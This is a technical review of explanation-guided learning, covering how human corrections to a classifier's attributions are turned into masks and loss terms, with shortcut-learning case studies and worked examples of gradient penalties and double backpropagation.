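# Training models on human corrections to their explanations: auxiliary losses and how they fail

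## What it means to correct a model's explanation

Explanation-guided learning is a family of methods for training a model on people's answers for each training example and their judgements about which parts of the example should count towards the answer. It grew out of work on explaining neural networks, where users could see that a classifier depended on something irrelevant but had no direct way to change that dependence. These methods turn the user's objection into an extra term in the loss (the quantity that training minimises) or into altered copies of the training examples. Some researchers call the field explanatory interactive learning, especially when a person gives corrections in rounds, and others call it machine learning from explanations.

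Chest X-rays are a well-documented case of the problem. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained an image classifier on X-rays pooled from two American hospital systems, Mount Sinai and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). The classifier reached an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two systems, but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it, so guessing gives 0.5.) Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays and 1.2% of the NIH ones, so a rule that ignores the image and ranks patients by hospital alone scores 0.861 on the pooled data. Within each hospital system, where that rule does no better than guessing, the classifier scored 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH.

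The Indiana data contained only 39 positive X-rays, so that drop alone would be weak evidence. Zech and colleagues therefore resampled the training data to control the disease rate at each site. With a pneumonia rate of 5% at both sites, the AUC was 0.739 on the training hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. With rates of 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, it rose to 0.899 on the training hospitals and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. A separate network trained to identify the hospital was correct on more than 99.9% of X-rays from the two sites, and its heatmaps highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image. Nobody showed that the pneumonia classifier used the token, and most regions of an NIH image were enough to identify the hospital. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* describes a similar failure in COVID-19 classifiers, which lost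 half their predictive performance at a new hospital system.

Correcting labels doesn't help here. Suppose a Mount Sinai patient has pneumonia and the classifier marks the X-ray positive mostly because of the hospital it came from. The label is also positive, so the prediction loss is small and a reviewer who checks the labels finds nothing to change. *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) makes the general point that feedback on labels can correct a model only where its prediction is wrong. More X-rays from the same hospitals would carry the same correlation between hospital and pneumonia. The training data don't indicate which part of the image should matter, and a correction to the explanation adds some of that information.

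### How explanation methods work

A person can only correct a fault that an explanation reveals. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out posts. The explanation for one post gave high scores to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which were left over from message headers. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

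Most explanations of this kind are attributions, which score each pixel or word by how much it counted in the output. The simplest is the input gradient, the derivative of the output with respect to each input value. A large value means that a slight change to that pixel would move the prediction. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, favour it because it is much faster to compute than methods that query the model repeatedly, though they note that it can be uninformatively small far from the decision boundary. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give an extreme example, the one-input network $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1-x)$. The output rises from 0 to 1 between $x=0$ and $x=2$, but the function is flat beyond $x=1$, so the gradient at $x=2$ is zero and the input gets no credit for the change it caused.

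Integrated gradients, their remedy, adds up gradients along a straight line from a neutral baseline $x'$ (a black image, say) to the actual input $x$:

$$\text{IntegratedGrads}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The scores always sum to $F(x) - F(x')$. In the one-input example, the method gives the input a score of 1, which is the whole change. Each explanation takes 20 to 300 gradient computations, and someone has to choose the baseline $x'$.

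*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) works on convolutional networks, image models whose layers keep a spatial grid of detected features. It takes the gradient of a class score with respect to each feature map in the last convolutional layer and averages it over positions to get a weight for that map. It then adds up the weighted maps and sets negative values to zero. The result is a coarse heatmap, 14 × 14 cells in the paper's experiments, which is then stretched to the size of the image.

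LIME, developed by Ribeiro and colleagues, works without access to the model's internals. It repeatedly deletes random subsets of words or image patches from the input and records the model's output each time. It then fits a small linear model to the results, giving more weight to samples close to the original, and uses the coefficients as the attribution.

SHAP, introduced by Lundberg and Lee (2017) in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, scores features using an idea from game theory. It starts from the average prediction, reveals the features one at a time, and records how much the expected prediction changes at each step. A feature's score is its average change over all possible orderings. Lundberg and Lee proved that, among methods that explain an output as a sum of feature scores, only this one meets three reasonable conditions, one of which is that the scores add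 up to the output. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the proof doesn't settle what the model's output should be when a feature is missing. Someone must decide that first, and different decisions give different scores.

Two explanation methods can both have good formal properties and still disagree. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 3$ and a baseline of zero. Integrated gradients assigns all the credit to $x_1$, while SHAP, which averages over orderings of the inputs, splits it equally. The researchers call the choice between the two "somewhat subjective". A person who objects to an explanation is therefore objecting both to the model and to one method's account of it.

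Attention weights, which many language models use to compute a weighted average over the words of the input, may not explain a model's predictions. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested this on recurrent networks, which read a text in order, one word at a time. The weights correlated only weakly with gradients (0.37 on film reviews, where 1 is perfect agreement), and very different weights often produced the same prediction. The correlation was about 0.65 in simpler networks that process each word separately from the others. According to *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020), Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that such results do not rule out attention as explanation in every case, and proposed tests for when it can serve as one. They also found alternative weights with one of these tests.

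### The general objective

Given an explanation method and a human correction, the standard recipe is to choose the model's parameters so as to minimise a sum of two losses. In the notation that Friedrich and colleagues take from Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are Useful*, it reads:

$$\min_\theta \; L_{\text{pred}}(f_\theta(X), y) + \lambda\, L_{\text{exp}}(\text{expl}_\theta(X), \text{expl}_X)$$

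Here $X$ is the training inputs, $y$ their labels, $\theta$ the model's parameters and $f_\theta(X)$ its predictions. $L_{\text{pred}}$ is the ordinary prediction loss. The explanation loss, $L_{\text{exp}}$, measures the gap between the model's current explanation, $\text{expl}_\theta(X)$, and the one the person supplied, $\text{expl}_X$. The penalty weight $\lambda$ sets how much that gap counts, and $\lambda = 0$ gives normal training.

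For a skin-cancer classifier that depends on sticking plasters, $\text{expl}_\theta(X)$ would be the importance of the plaster region and $\text{expl}_X$ would be zero. Because the explanation depends on $\theta$, gradient descent can shrink the gap between the two by changing the model, if the explanation method is differentiable.

Rieger and colleagues state that correcting a model through its explanations requires a truthful explanation method. Ross and colleagues likewise say that if explanations faithfully describe a model's behaviour, constraining the explanations should constrain the behaviour.

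### Plausibility, faithfulness and reliance

An invented example shows how that condition can fail. Suppose an X-ray classifier has two inputs, a lung shadow $a$ and a hospital tag $t$, each 1 when present and 0 when absent, and computes the score

$$s = 0.1a + 1 - \max(0, 1 - 2t)$$

With both the tag and the lung shadow present, the score is 1.1. Deleting the tag cuts it to 0.1, while deleting the shadow only cuts it to 1.0, so the model relies heavily on the tag and slightly on the shadow. The input gradient at this image is 0.1 for the shadow and zero for the tag, because the score is flat with respect to the tag there. This explanation has high plausibility, since it agrees with what a radiologist would point to, but low faithfulness, since it does not match what the model uses. Integrated gradients from a blank baseline gives 0.1 to the shadow and 1.0 to the tag, which is faithful but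 implausible.

An explanation loss that penalises the input gradient on the tag has no effect on this image, because that gradient is already zero. On an image without the tag, the gradient is 2 and the penalty would have an effect, but only if the person had thought to mark an empty corner.

*Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel, 2026) measures plausibility and reliance separately. It measures plausibility by comparing attributions with an outline of the object. It measures reliance without using attributions, by subtracting the model's accuracy on images that contain only the shortcut from its accuracy on images that contain only the object.

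### Origins and the interactive loop

In 1992 Drucker and Le Cun showed that penalising the size of a network's input gradients across the whole input can improve its accuracy on new data. In 2007 Zaidan and colleagues trained support vector machines, a type of classifier common before deep learning, on film reviews in which annotators had also marked the passages that justified the label, which they called annotator rationales. Ross and colleagues combined the two ideas in 2017 by penalising input gradients only in regions that a person had marked as irrelevant.

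A parallel line of work came from research on user interfaces. *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (Teso, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) traces it to EluciDebug, an email sorter that showed users which words drove its decisions and let them adjust the weights by hand. Users can practically do this with a simple word-counting model, but a deep network has no single weight for a feature like "hospital tag", so the correction has to be made through training.

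Teso and Kersting (2018), in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, built this into a loop. Friedrich and colleagues later named its steps select, explain, obtain and revise. The program selects an example and shows the user the model's prediction with an explanation. It obtains the user's feedback, revises the model, and repeats until the budget runs out or the model is good enough. Three cases can arise:

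- The prediction and the explanation are both right, and the user does nothing.
- The prediction is wrong. The user supplies the correct label, and the loop makes no use of the explanation.
- The prediction is right and the explanation is wrong. The user marks the parts that the explanation wrongly presents as relevant.

The last case was new. In active learning, the older framework on which the loop builds, people provide only labels, usually for examples on which the model is uncertain. This is a poor way to find shortcuts, because a model with a good shortcut tends to be confident and correct. Teso and Kersting revised the model by adding counterexamples to the training data, and noted that a gradient penalty could be used in the same loop.

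### Three test beds

Most experiments in this field use data with a known shortcut. Ross and colleagues made Decoy MNIST from a standard collection of handwritten digits by placing a 4 × 4 grey square in a randomly chosen corner of each image. In the training set the shade is $255 - 25y$, where $y$ is the digit, so the digit can be worked out from the shade alone. In the test set the shade is random. A small network that scored 96% on the ordinary test set scored 99.6% on the decoy training images and 55% on the decoy test images. A variant uses pictures of clothing. These datasets can be criticised as toys, but the position of the shortcut is known exactly and the shifted test set takes no extra work to make. Researchers still use them, for instance in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025).

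Rieger and colleagues used 21,654 skin-lesion images from the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC), 19,372 benign and 2,282 malignant. About half of the benign images show a coloured patch next to the lesion, and none of the malignant ones do. A classifier can therefore correctly label thousands of images as benign just by detecting the patch. It might also label a malignant lesion as benign if there were a patch beside it, but the dataset has no such images to test this on. Friedrich and colleagues instead remove images with patches from the test set, which keeps the shortcut from raising the test score but doesn't measure whether it would make the classifier miss malignant lesions with patches. They also warn that the images may contain other, unidentified shortcuts.

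Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020), in *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, also studied a shortcut they had not planted. They infected sugar-beet plants with a leaf-spot fungus, cut discs from the leaves, laid them on agar (a nutrient solution set to a gel) and photographed them over five days, together with discs from healthy plants. Some of the images were hyperspectral, recording many more wavelengths than a colour photograph. On these images, a network distinguished infected from healthy discs with 99% balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes), although only about half of the infected discs had visible spots. Grad-CAM heatmaps showed that for infected discs the network used the agar, which did reflect light differently around diseased tissue. A plant biologist judged that the background was always a wrong reason, so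 the team could make a mask for every image from that one judgement. No agar-free test set existed, so they made a substitute by overwriting the background of the test images.

### The six-method comparison

Results on these test beds are hard to compare across papers because each group used its own models and measures. Friedrich and colleagues tested six methods under one protocol on Decoy MNIST, its clothing variant, and the ISIC 2019 images.

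| Method | Explanation method | Mask marks | Feedback enters as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right for the Right Reasons (RRR) | Input gradient | Shortcut | Penalty |
| RRR-G | Grad-CAM | Shortcut | Penalty |
| Right for Better Reasons (RBR) | Influence functions | Shortcut | Penalty |
| CDEP | Contextual decomposition | Shortcut | Penalty |
| HINT | Grad-CAM | Relevant region | Reward |
| Counterexamples (CE) | LIME | Shortcut | New training images |

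Ross and colleagues proposed the RRR loss, Rieger and colleagues proposed CDEP, and Teso and Kersting proposed CE. Influence functions take a lot of computation because they rely on second-order derivatives. Contextual decomposition splits the network's output into the contribution of a marked region and the contribution of everything else. RRR, RRR-G and RBR differ mainly in their explanation method, so comparing them gives some idea of how much that choice matters.

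The masks came from the known positions of the shortcuts rather than from people, so the experiments tested how each method uses feedback, not how well people can give it. The team trained a small convolutional network on the two decoy sets and a larger one, VGG16, on the skin images. Training lasted 50 epochs (passes through the training data), with five runs per result.

They measured accuracy on test data without a working shortcut. They also measured a "wrong reason" score, which is the share of the shortcut region where the attribution exceeds a threshold. They computed this score for every model with input gradients, Grad-CAM and LIME. RRR, RRR-G and HINT each trained on one of these three attributions, called the guided attribution, and the other two are unguided. RBR, CDEP and CE did not train on any of the three.

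Three further tests on the decoy sets vary the feedback. The first test replaces the correct mask with either an incomplete one that covers half of the grey square or an arbitrary one, a small rectangle that touches neither the square nor the digit. An arbitrary mask contains no useful information, so a sound method should gain nothing from it. The second test reduces the number of masks. In the third, the network trains normally for 50 epochs, until it depends on the squares, and only then receives corrections. This is closer to how a developer would encounter the problem in practice.

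## Collecting corrections and encoding them as masks or targets

In the six-method comparison, the masks came from the known positions of the shortcuts. Outside a benchmark, a person has to look at examples and mark what is wrong, and the developer has to turn those marks into numbers that a loss can use.

### What the annotator sees

In the interactive loop, the annotator responds to the model's own attribution, usually drawn as a heatmap or coloured words. In the counterexample method, as Friedrich and colleagues define it, a mark counts only where the attribution is nonzero, so an annotator cannot object to a cue that the explanation missed.

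In many text datasets, annotators see a text with its correct label and highlight the words that justify the label, often before anyone has trained a model. Joshi, Chan and colleagues (2022) trained language models on such highlights in *ER-TEST*. The highlights are easy to reuse, but they record how people solve the task, not what a particular model got wrong.

Another weakness of the loop is that the program chooses the examples. In *Toward Machine-Guided, Human-Initiated Explanatory Interactive Learning*, Popordanoska, Kumar and Teso (2020) built a dataset in which 100 red points form 25 small clusters and 941 blue points fill the space between them. A classifier trained on about ten points recognised only a few of the red clusters and confidently labelled the others blue. When it requested labels for the points with the least certain predictions, it kept choosing points near the clusters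 it already recognised, where its predictions soon became accurate. An annotator would see a series of correct predictions with sensible explanations and conclude that the model works everywhere.

Popordanoska and colleagues call this narrative bias. They propose showing the annotator a summary of the model's behaviour over the whole dataset and letting the annotator pick the examples. They tested this only with simulated annotators, and they note that such a summary takes more effort to read and may approximate the model poorly.

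### From marks to numbers

The simplest encoding is a pixel mask. Ross and colleagues use a matrix $A$ with a row for each training example and a column for each input value, where $A_{nd} = 1$ means input $d$ should not matter for example $n$. A row of zeros adds nothing to the explanation loss, so unannotated examples can stay in the training data. Ross and colleagues penalise the use of marked pixels instead of deleting them, because a person's mask may be imprecise.

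Drawing a box around an object is much faster than outlining it. *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations* (Rao, Böhle and colleagues, 2023) uses boxes to make one mask for each class in a photograph. The mask has ones, which here mark relevant pixels, inside every box around an object of that class and zeros elsewhere. A photograph of a person on a bicycle gets two masks, and any part of the person outside the bicycle's box counts as irrelevant to the label "bicycle".

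Highlighted words can be encoded either as a mask or as a target for the attribution to match. For example, an annotator might highlight "utterly" and "dull" in the invented review "The plot was utterly dull", which has a negative label.

| | The | plot | was | utterly | dull |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highlights | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Irrelevance mask | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Target distribution | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
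| Attribution before training | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Attribution after training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The irrelevance mask swaps the 0s and 1s. The target distribution divides each 1 by the number of highlighted words, so that its entries sum to 1 and a loss can compare it with an attribution that also sums to 1. Before training, 70% of the attribution falls on the first three words, which is an error under both encodings. After training, a loss using the mask is zero, but one using the target would still push the attribution on "utterly" up from 0.1 to 0.5, although the annotator never claimed that the two words matter equally.

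Tokenization can also change the target, because many language models split longer words into pieces. If "utterly" became two pieces and "dull" stayed whole, each of the three highlighted pieces would get a third of the weight, so "utterly" would count twice as much as "dull".

Both encodings also treat every unhighlighted word as irrelevant. An annotator asked only to mark errors in the first attribution might mark "plot" alone, which gives the mask (0, 1, 0, 0, 0) and lets the model use every other word.

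### Why irrelevance is easier to state

Friedrich and colleagues argue that people find it easier to identify a wrong reason than a right one, partly because the relevant region of an image is usually much smaller than the irrelevant region. For example, a dermatologist can tell at a glance that a sticking plaster is irrelevant to a diagnosis, but would find it harder to outline exactly the part of a lesion that indicates malignancy.

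Ross and colleagues add a mathematical reason. The gradient for an irrelevant pixel has an obvious target, which is zero. Nobody knows in advance how large the gradient for a relevant pixel should be, and it should often be small far from the decision boundary.

An irrelevance mask rules out one cue but doesn't identify the right one. Even when annotators mark the relevant region, a model can still use the shortcut alongside it.

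### One judgement for many examples

A single judgement can cover a whole class or dataset if the cue is irrelevant in every example and a program can find it. The plant biologist's judgement about the agar background is one example. Ross and colleagues warn against assuming that a cue is always irrelevant, since many features matter in some examples and not in others.

For text, a word list can replace highlights made for each example. Joshi and colleagues merged two published lists of emotionally loaded words and marked every listed word in the training reviews as relevant. Models trained on short film reviews without highlights reached 89.8% accuracy on long film reviews, compared with 94.8% for models trained with highlights made for each review and 95.8% for those trained with the word list. The ranking was the same on product and restaurant reviews, with smaller gaps. The word list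 did worse than individual highlights on tests where a small edit reverses the meaning, and on template sentences that test specific skills such as handling negation. This weakness is predictable, because a list also marks "great" in "not great".

Some objections concern a property of an object, not a place in the image. Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting (2020), in *Right for the Right Concept*, trained a network on handwritten digits whose colours predicted the label in the training set but not in the test set. It scored 100% on the training images and 23% on the test images. Its heatmaps correctly highlighted the digit, but the network was using the digit's colour instead of its shape. A mask that marks whole pixels can't express that objection.

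Stammer and colleagues therefore split the model into two parts. The first turns a picture of simple solid objects into a table, with a row for each object and columns for its possible shapes, sizes, materials and colours. The second classifies the picture from the table, and integrated gradients score the table's entries. The rule "Never use the colour grey" becomes a mask with a one in the grey column of every row. A rule can apply to one picture, one class or the whole dataset, and each picture's mask combines all the rules that apply to it.

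Stammer and colleagues tested the grey rule on three classes of pictures. The first class contains a large cube and a large cylinder, and the cube is always grey in training but can be any colour in the test set. The rule raised test accuracy on that class from 53.0% to 83.5%, but accuracy across all three classes only rose from 81.7% to 83.3%. As the classes are the same size, average accuracy on the other two must have fallen from about 96% to 83%, a drop they don't discuss. Giving the model the full correct rule for every class raised overall accuracy to 91.3%.

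Pixel masks barely helped an ordinary image classifier on these pictures (70.3% to 70.8%), but they helped more on a version with seven classes (84.5% to 89.3%). The concept-level results, however, used simulated feedback and a model whose first part had already learned from pictures with labelled attributes, which most real datasets lack.

### How much feedback is needed

The earliest estimate of how many annotations are needed comes from a toy task. Ross and colleagues made tiny images that a network could classify using either the corner pixels or the top row. Networks always learned the corner rule. Masks over the corners made them switch, but this took about 1,000 annotated images, or 5% of the data. When every training batch included annotated images, 50 were enough (0.2%). The gap arises because, with 50 annotated images and random batches of 256, around half of the batches would contain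 none and so apply no correction.

Friedrich and colleagues varied the number of masks on the two decoy datasets. The gradient penalty, RRR, needed only a few dozen masks to overcome the shortcut, while training on counterexamples needed considerably more.

With boxes on just 25 photographs of everyday scenes, 1% of the training set, Rao and colleagues raised the share of attribution inside the boxes by up to 23 percentage points. Boxes on 10% of the images worked about as well as boxes on all of them. Enlarging the boxes by up to 50% made almost no difference with a loss that rewards attribution anywhere inside the box, but it worsened results with a loss that pushes attribution to fill the box evenly.

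Those figures only show that the explanations changed. A better test used bird photographs in which waterbirds always appeared on water during training. With boxes on 1% of the images, accuracy on waterbirds photographed on land rose from 43.4% to 56.1%. This is a real improvement for very little work, but the model still misclassified 44% of those birds.

Joshi and colleagues timed 178 crowd workers, who took 110 seconds on average to highlight words for a known label, 141 seconds to choose a label, and 263 seconds to do both. Starting from 1,000 labelled reviews, 30 minutes of highlighting gave the same accuracy on new kinds of review as about 24 hours of further labelling. At their stated rates, that is about 50 highlighted reviews against about 1,850 new labels. Those rates are three times what one worker could manage at the measured speeds, so each "hour" is closer to three hours of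 a person's time, but this applies equally to both tasks and doesn't change the comparison.

The benefit of highlighting levelled off as the time budget grew. With more than about five hours, adding new reviews with both labels and highlights was better than adding labels alone.

The choice of which reviews to highlight mattered a great deal, and highlighting more of them did not reliably improve accuracy. Accuracy on long film reviews was 92.4% with highlights on a random 5% of the reviews and 89.8% with highlights on a random 50%, the same as with none. The best 5% were reviews in which even the model's top attribution scores were low. Highlighting those gave 96.5%, slightly more than highlighting every review (95.5%). Highlighting the half on which the model was least confident, a common choice in active learning, gave 76.7%. Each figure averages only three runs, and some vary widely between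 runs, so the exact ranking is uncertain.

### What incomplete masks do

People will also miss parts of a shortcut. Friedrich and colleagues simulated this with masks that covered half of the marked region. The table gives the change in test accuracy, in percentage points, from a model trained without feedback. That model scored 78.9% on the digits and 58.3% on the clothing.

| Method | Digits, full mask | Digits, half mask | Clothing, full mask | Clothing, half mask |
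|---|---|---|---|---|
| RRR | +19.9 | +19.6 | +31.1 | +24.2 |
| RRR-G | +18.5 | +9.5 | +20.3 | +12.4 |
| RBR | +20.2 | +17.2 | +29.3 | +16.0 |
| CDEP | +18.2 | +17.9 | +18.4 | +16.8 |
| HINT | +17.7 | +17.7 | −0.1 | +21.0 |
| Counterexamples | +20.0 | +6.7 | +29.4 | +3.4 |

Friedrich and colleagues conclude that half masks work nearly as well as full ones. That is fair for most of the loss-based methods on the digit images, but RRR-G lost about half of its gain there, and RBR lost nearly half of its gain on the clothing images. CDEP's apparent robustness is little evidence for the conclusion, because CDEP gained almost as much from arbitrary masks.

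Counterexamples lost most of their benefit on both datasets. The method adds copies of the images with the marked pixels randomised. When the mask covers half of the grey square, the model can still predict the label from the other half in every copy, and the original images remain in the training set.

HINT gained nothing with full masks of the garments. Friedrich and colleagues suggest that rewarding the relevant region was not enough to overcome the shortcut. But HINT gained 21 points with half masks of the same garments, so the failure may have more to do with how the full-mask run was tuned.

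### Disagreement between annotators

Annotators often highlight different words. In the timing study by Joshi and colleagues, overlap between workers' highlights was 0.78 when they knew the label and 0.66 when they also had to choose it.

Suppose one person highlights only "dull" in the review above, a second highlights "utterly dull", and a third highlights "plot" and "dull". The union of their highlights is (0, 1, 0, 1, 1) and the intersection is (0, 0, 0, 0, 1). In *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) compared the two on a hate-speech dataset by training four language models to attend to the highlighted words. The union mostly gave better results, which suggests that words only some annotators chose still carry useful information. The evidence is modest, since it comes from one dataset with three runs per model, and training on highlights improved only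 about half of the tasks they tried. They did not test a target proportional to the votes for each word, which here would be (0, 0.2, 0, 0.2, 0.6).

### Masks drawn by models

Software can draw masks without annotators. Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From Attribution to Action*, tried masks from Segment Anything, a general-purpose model that outlines objects in images. In one of their two benchmarks, accuracy was lower with these masks than with unguided training on all four photo collections, falling from 80.3% to 77.7% on one of them, although they write that the masks improved on unguided training. Even using each pixel's brightness as the mask did better than using Segment Anything. Segment Anything receives no information about the task, and in one picture of dogs it mainly outlined the surroundings.

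Their alternative is a small network, the masker, that learns alongside the classifier. It looks for a compact region $M(x)$ that makes the classifier confident in the correct label $y$ when it sees only that region, and unconfident when it sees only the rest. The training pushes this difference towards 1:

$$f_y(x \odot M(x)) - f_y(x \odot (1 - M(x)))$$

Here $f_y$ is the probability the classifier gives to the correct label, and $\odot$ multiplies the image by the mask pixel by pixel. The masker beat training without guidance on three of the four collections. When Hong and colleagues trained on one collection and tested on another, the masker beat ordinary training in 8 of 12 pairings.

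This objective includes no human judgement, which limits its value for correcting shortcuts. If a hospital tag predicts the diagnosis in the training data, a region containing the tag makes the classifier confident in the correct label, so the masker can mark the tag as relevant.

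## Penalising input gradients in marked regions

The most direct way to correct a model with a mask is to make its output insensitive to small changes in the marked pixels. Ross and colleagues did this in 2017 by penalising the input gradient at those pixels. Their method appears as RRR in the six-method comparison.

### The loss term by term

For training example $n$, class $k$ and input value $d$, the loss is

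$$L = -\sum_{n}\sum_{k} y_{nk}\log \hat{y}_{nk} \;+\; \lambda \sum_{n}\sum_{d}\left(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_{k}\log \hat{y}_{nk}\right)^2 +\; \beta\sum_i \theta_i^2$$

The first term is the cross-entropy, the usual prediction loss for classifiers. The label $y_{nk}$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, so for each example this term is minus the logarithm of the probability $\hat{y}$ that the model gives to the correct class. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.3.

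The second term, the explanation loss, adds up the log-probabilities of all the classes and takes the derivative of the sum with respect to each input value. Multiplying by the mask $A$ keeps only the derivatives at marked positions. Squaring removes the sign, since the model should not use a shortcut as evidence either for or against a class.

The third term is weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights anywhere in the network, with a coefficient $\beta$ of 0.0001. Ross and colleagues mostly set the penalty weight $\lambda$ to 1,000, which made the first two terms similar in size.

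If the mask is all ones, the loss is close to the whole-input penalty in Drucker and Le Cun's *Improving generalization performance using double backpropagation* (1992), which penalises the gradient of the prediction loss. Ross and colleagues tried using only the log-probability of the predicted class. This worked about as well as the sum over all classes but was slightly less stable, perhaps because the predicted class changes abruptly at the decision boundary.

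The loss only reduces gradients in regions someone has marked as irrelevant. Gradients on relevant pixels have no target as obvious as zero, and rewarding large ones could encourage the model to stay unsure, because a classifier's probability changes fastest when it is undecided.

On a laptop, Ross and colleagues computed an input gradient for a Decoy MNIST image in 0.000045 seconds, while a LIME explanation took 1.54 seconds. Input gradients are therefore fast enough to compute for every annotated example each time it appears in training.

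### Double backpropagation

Training by gradient descent needs the derivative of the loss with respect to the weights. Here the loss itself contains a derivative with respect to the input, so the program has to differentiate twice. Drucker and Le Cun call this double backpropagation.

In an invented example, a classifier has two inputs, a lung shadow $a$ and a hospital tag $t$, each 1 when present and 0 when absent. It computes a score $s = 0.2a + 2t$, which gives most of the weight to the tag, a shortcut. It then converts the score to a probability of pneumonia, $p = 1/(1+e^{-s})$. The image shows both the shadow and the tag, and a radiologist has marked the tag as irrelevant.

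1. The forward pass computes the prediction. The score is 2.2, so $p$ is 0.90.
2. The first backward pass computes the gradient with respect to the input. The two log-probabilities are $\log p$ and $\log(1-p)$, and the derivative of their sum with respect to the tag is $(1-2p)$ times the tag's weight. That is $-0.8 \times 2 = -1.6$, and its square, 2.56, is the penalty.
3. The second backward pass computes how the penalty changes with each weight. The answer is 3.71 for the tag's weight and 1.15 for the shadow's weight.

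Gradient descent moves each weight against its derivative, so the penalty lowers the tag's weight, as the radiologist wanted. It also has the unintended effect of lowering the shadow's weight, because the factor $(1-2p)$ shrinks as the model becomes less confident, and a smaller weight on the shadow makes this model less confident. This side effect is temporary here because it is proportional to the square of the tag's weight. Once that weight is near zero, the prediction loss can raise the shadow's weight freely.

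In a deep network, the third step is more complicated because the input gradient depends on the weights of every layer. *A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation* (Etmann, 2019) treats the forward pass and the first backward pass as a single network of twice the depth. The second differentiation is then ordinary backpropagation through this longer network, first through the part that computed the input gradient and then through the part that computed the prediction.

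The extra passes slow training. Etmann counts the large linear operations, such as matrix multiplications and convolutions, in a network of $L$ layers. A normal training step takes $2L-1$ of them, and a step with a gradient penalty generally takes $5L-2$. With ten layers, that is 19 operations for a normal step and 48 with the penalty. Drucker and Le Cun's version takes 39 for the same network, because it penalises the gradient of the prediction loss, and a normal training step already does most of the work of computing that gradient.

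Software libraries can do the second differentiation automatically, but not always by default. In PyTorch, the developer has to turn on the `create_graph` option, which records how the first gradient was computed. Without that record, PyTorch treats the input gradient as a constant during training, so a penalty on it cannot change the weights.

*Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness* (2019) describes a way to approximate penalties on the whole input with less compute. One backward pass finds the direction in which the loss changes fastest. The program then moves the input a short step in that direction, measures how much the loss changes, and differentiates that change with respect to the weights, treating the direction as fixed. This replaces double backpropagation with two ordinary backward passes.

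A network built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged, is linear within each of many small regions of input space. The gradient of its raw scores is therefore constant inside a region and jumps at the border. The penalty can jump there too, which can make gradient descent harder. Etmann argues that this matters little in practice, because training averages the penalty over a batch of examples and the average is much smoother.

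### How confidence changes the penalty

Ross and colleagues report that penalising the gradients of log-probabilities worked better than the alternatives they tried. The X-ray example suggests why. The table gives the squared gradient for the tag at three values of $p$, the probability of the correct class. The tag's weight $w$ is always 2, and $p$ varies because of the rest of the model.

| Penalised quantity | Gradient | $p = 0.5$ | $p = 0.9$ | $p = 0.999$ |
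|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | $p(1-p)w$ | 0.25 | 0.032 | 0.000004 |
| Log-probability of the correct class | $(1-p)w$ | 1 | 0.04 | 0.000004 |
| Sum of both log-probabilities | $(1-2p)w$ | 0 | 2.56 | 3.98 |
| Log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ | $w$ | 4 | 4 | 4 |

A penalty on the probability almost disappears when the model is confident, so greater confidence reduces it. In the example, the easiest way for the model to become more confident is to rely more on the tag. Raising the tag's weight from 2 to 3 cuts the penalty from 0.032 to 0.013, while lowering it to 1.5 increases the penalty to 0.038, so gradient descent on this penalty would strengthen the shortcut. At a weight of 7, the penalty is only 0.00003, yet deleting the tag from the image would drop the predicted probability from 0.999 to 0.55. The penalty on the summed log-probabilities would be about 49 at the same weight.

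The log-probability of the correct class has the same weakness, and so does its negative, the cross-entropy. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) derives the same factor of $1-p$ for language models, in work on tracing predictions to training data. The cross-entropy gradient vanishes as the model becomes certain of the correct class, but the gradient of the log-odds with respect to the model's raw scores does not. This covers only the final step, from raw scores to log-odds. If small changes to the tag in some image don't affect the raw scores, as in the earlier example where the score had stopped rising, the input gradient in the tag is zero under all four versions.

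Ross (2018), in *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations*, saw this saturation in trained networks. Defensive distillation, a training method meant to protect image classifiers against small malicious changes to their inputs, produced extremely confident models. On two of three image datasets, the models' loss gradients were so small that an attack based on them usually left the image unchanged, which made the models look robust. But images altered using a different model's gradients fooled them as they would any other classifier. The gradients were tiny because the models were so confident, and they indicated little about how the models would react to a real change in the input.

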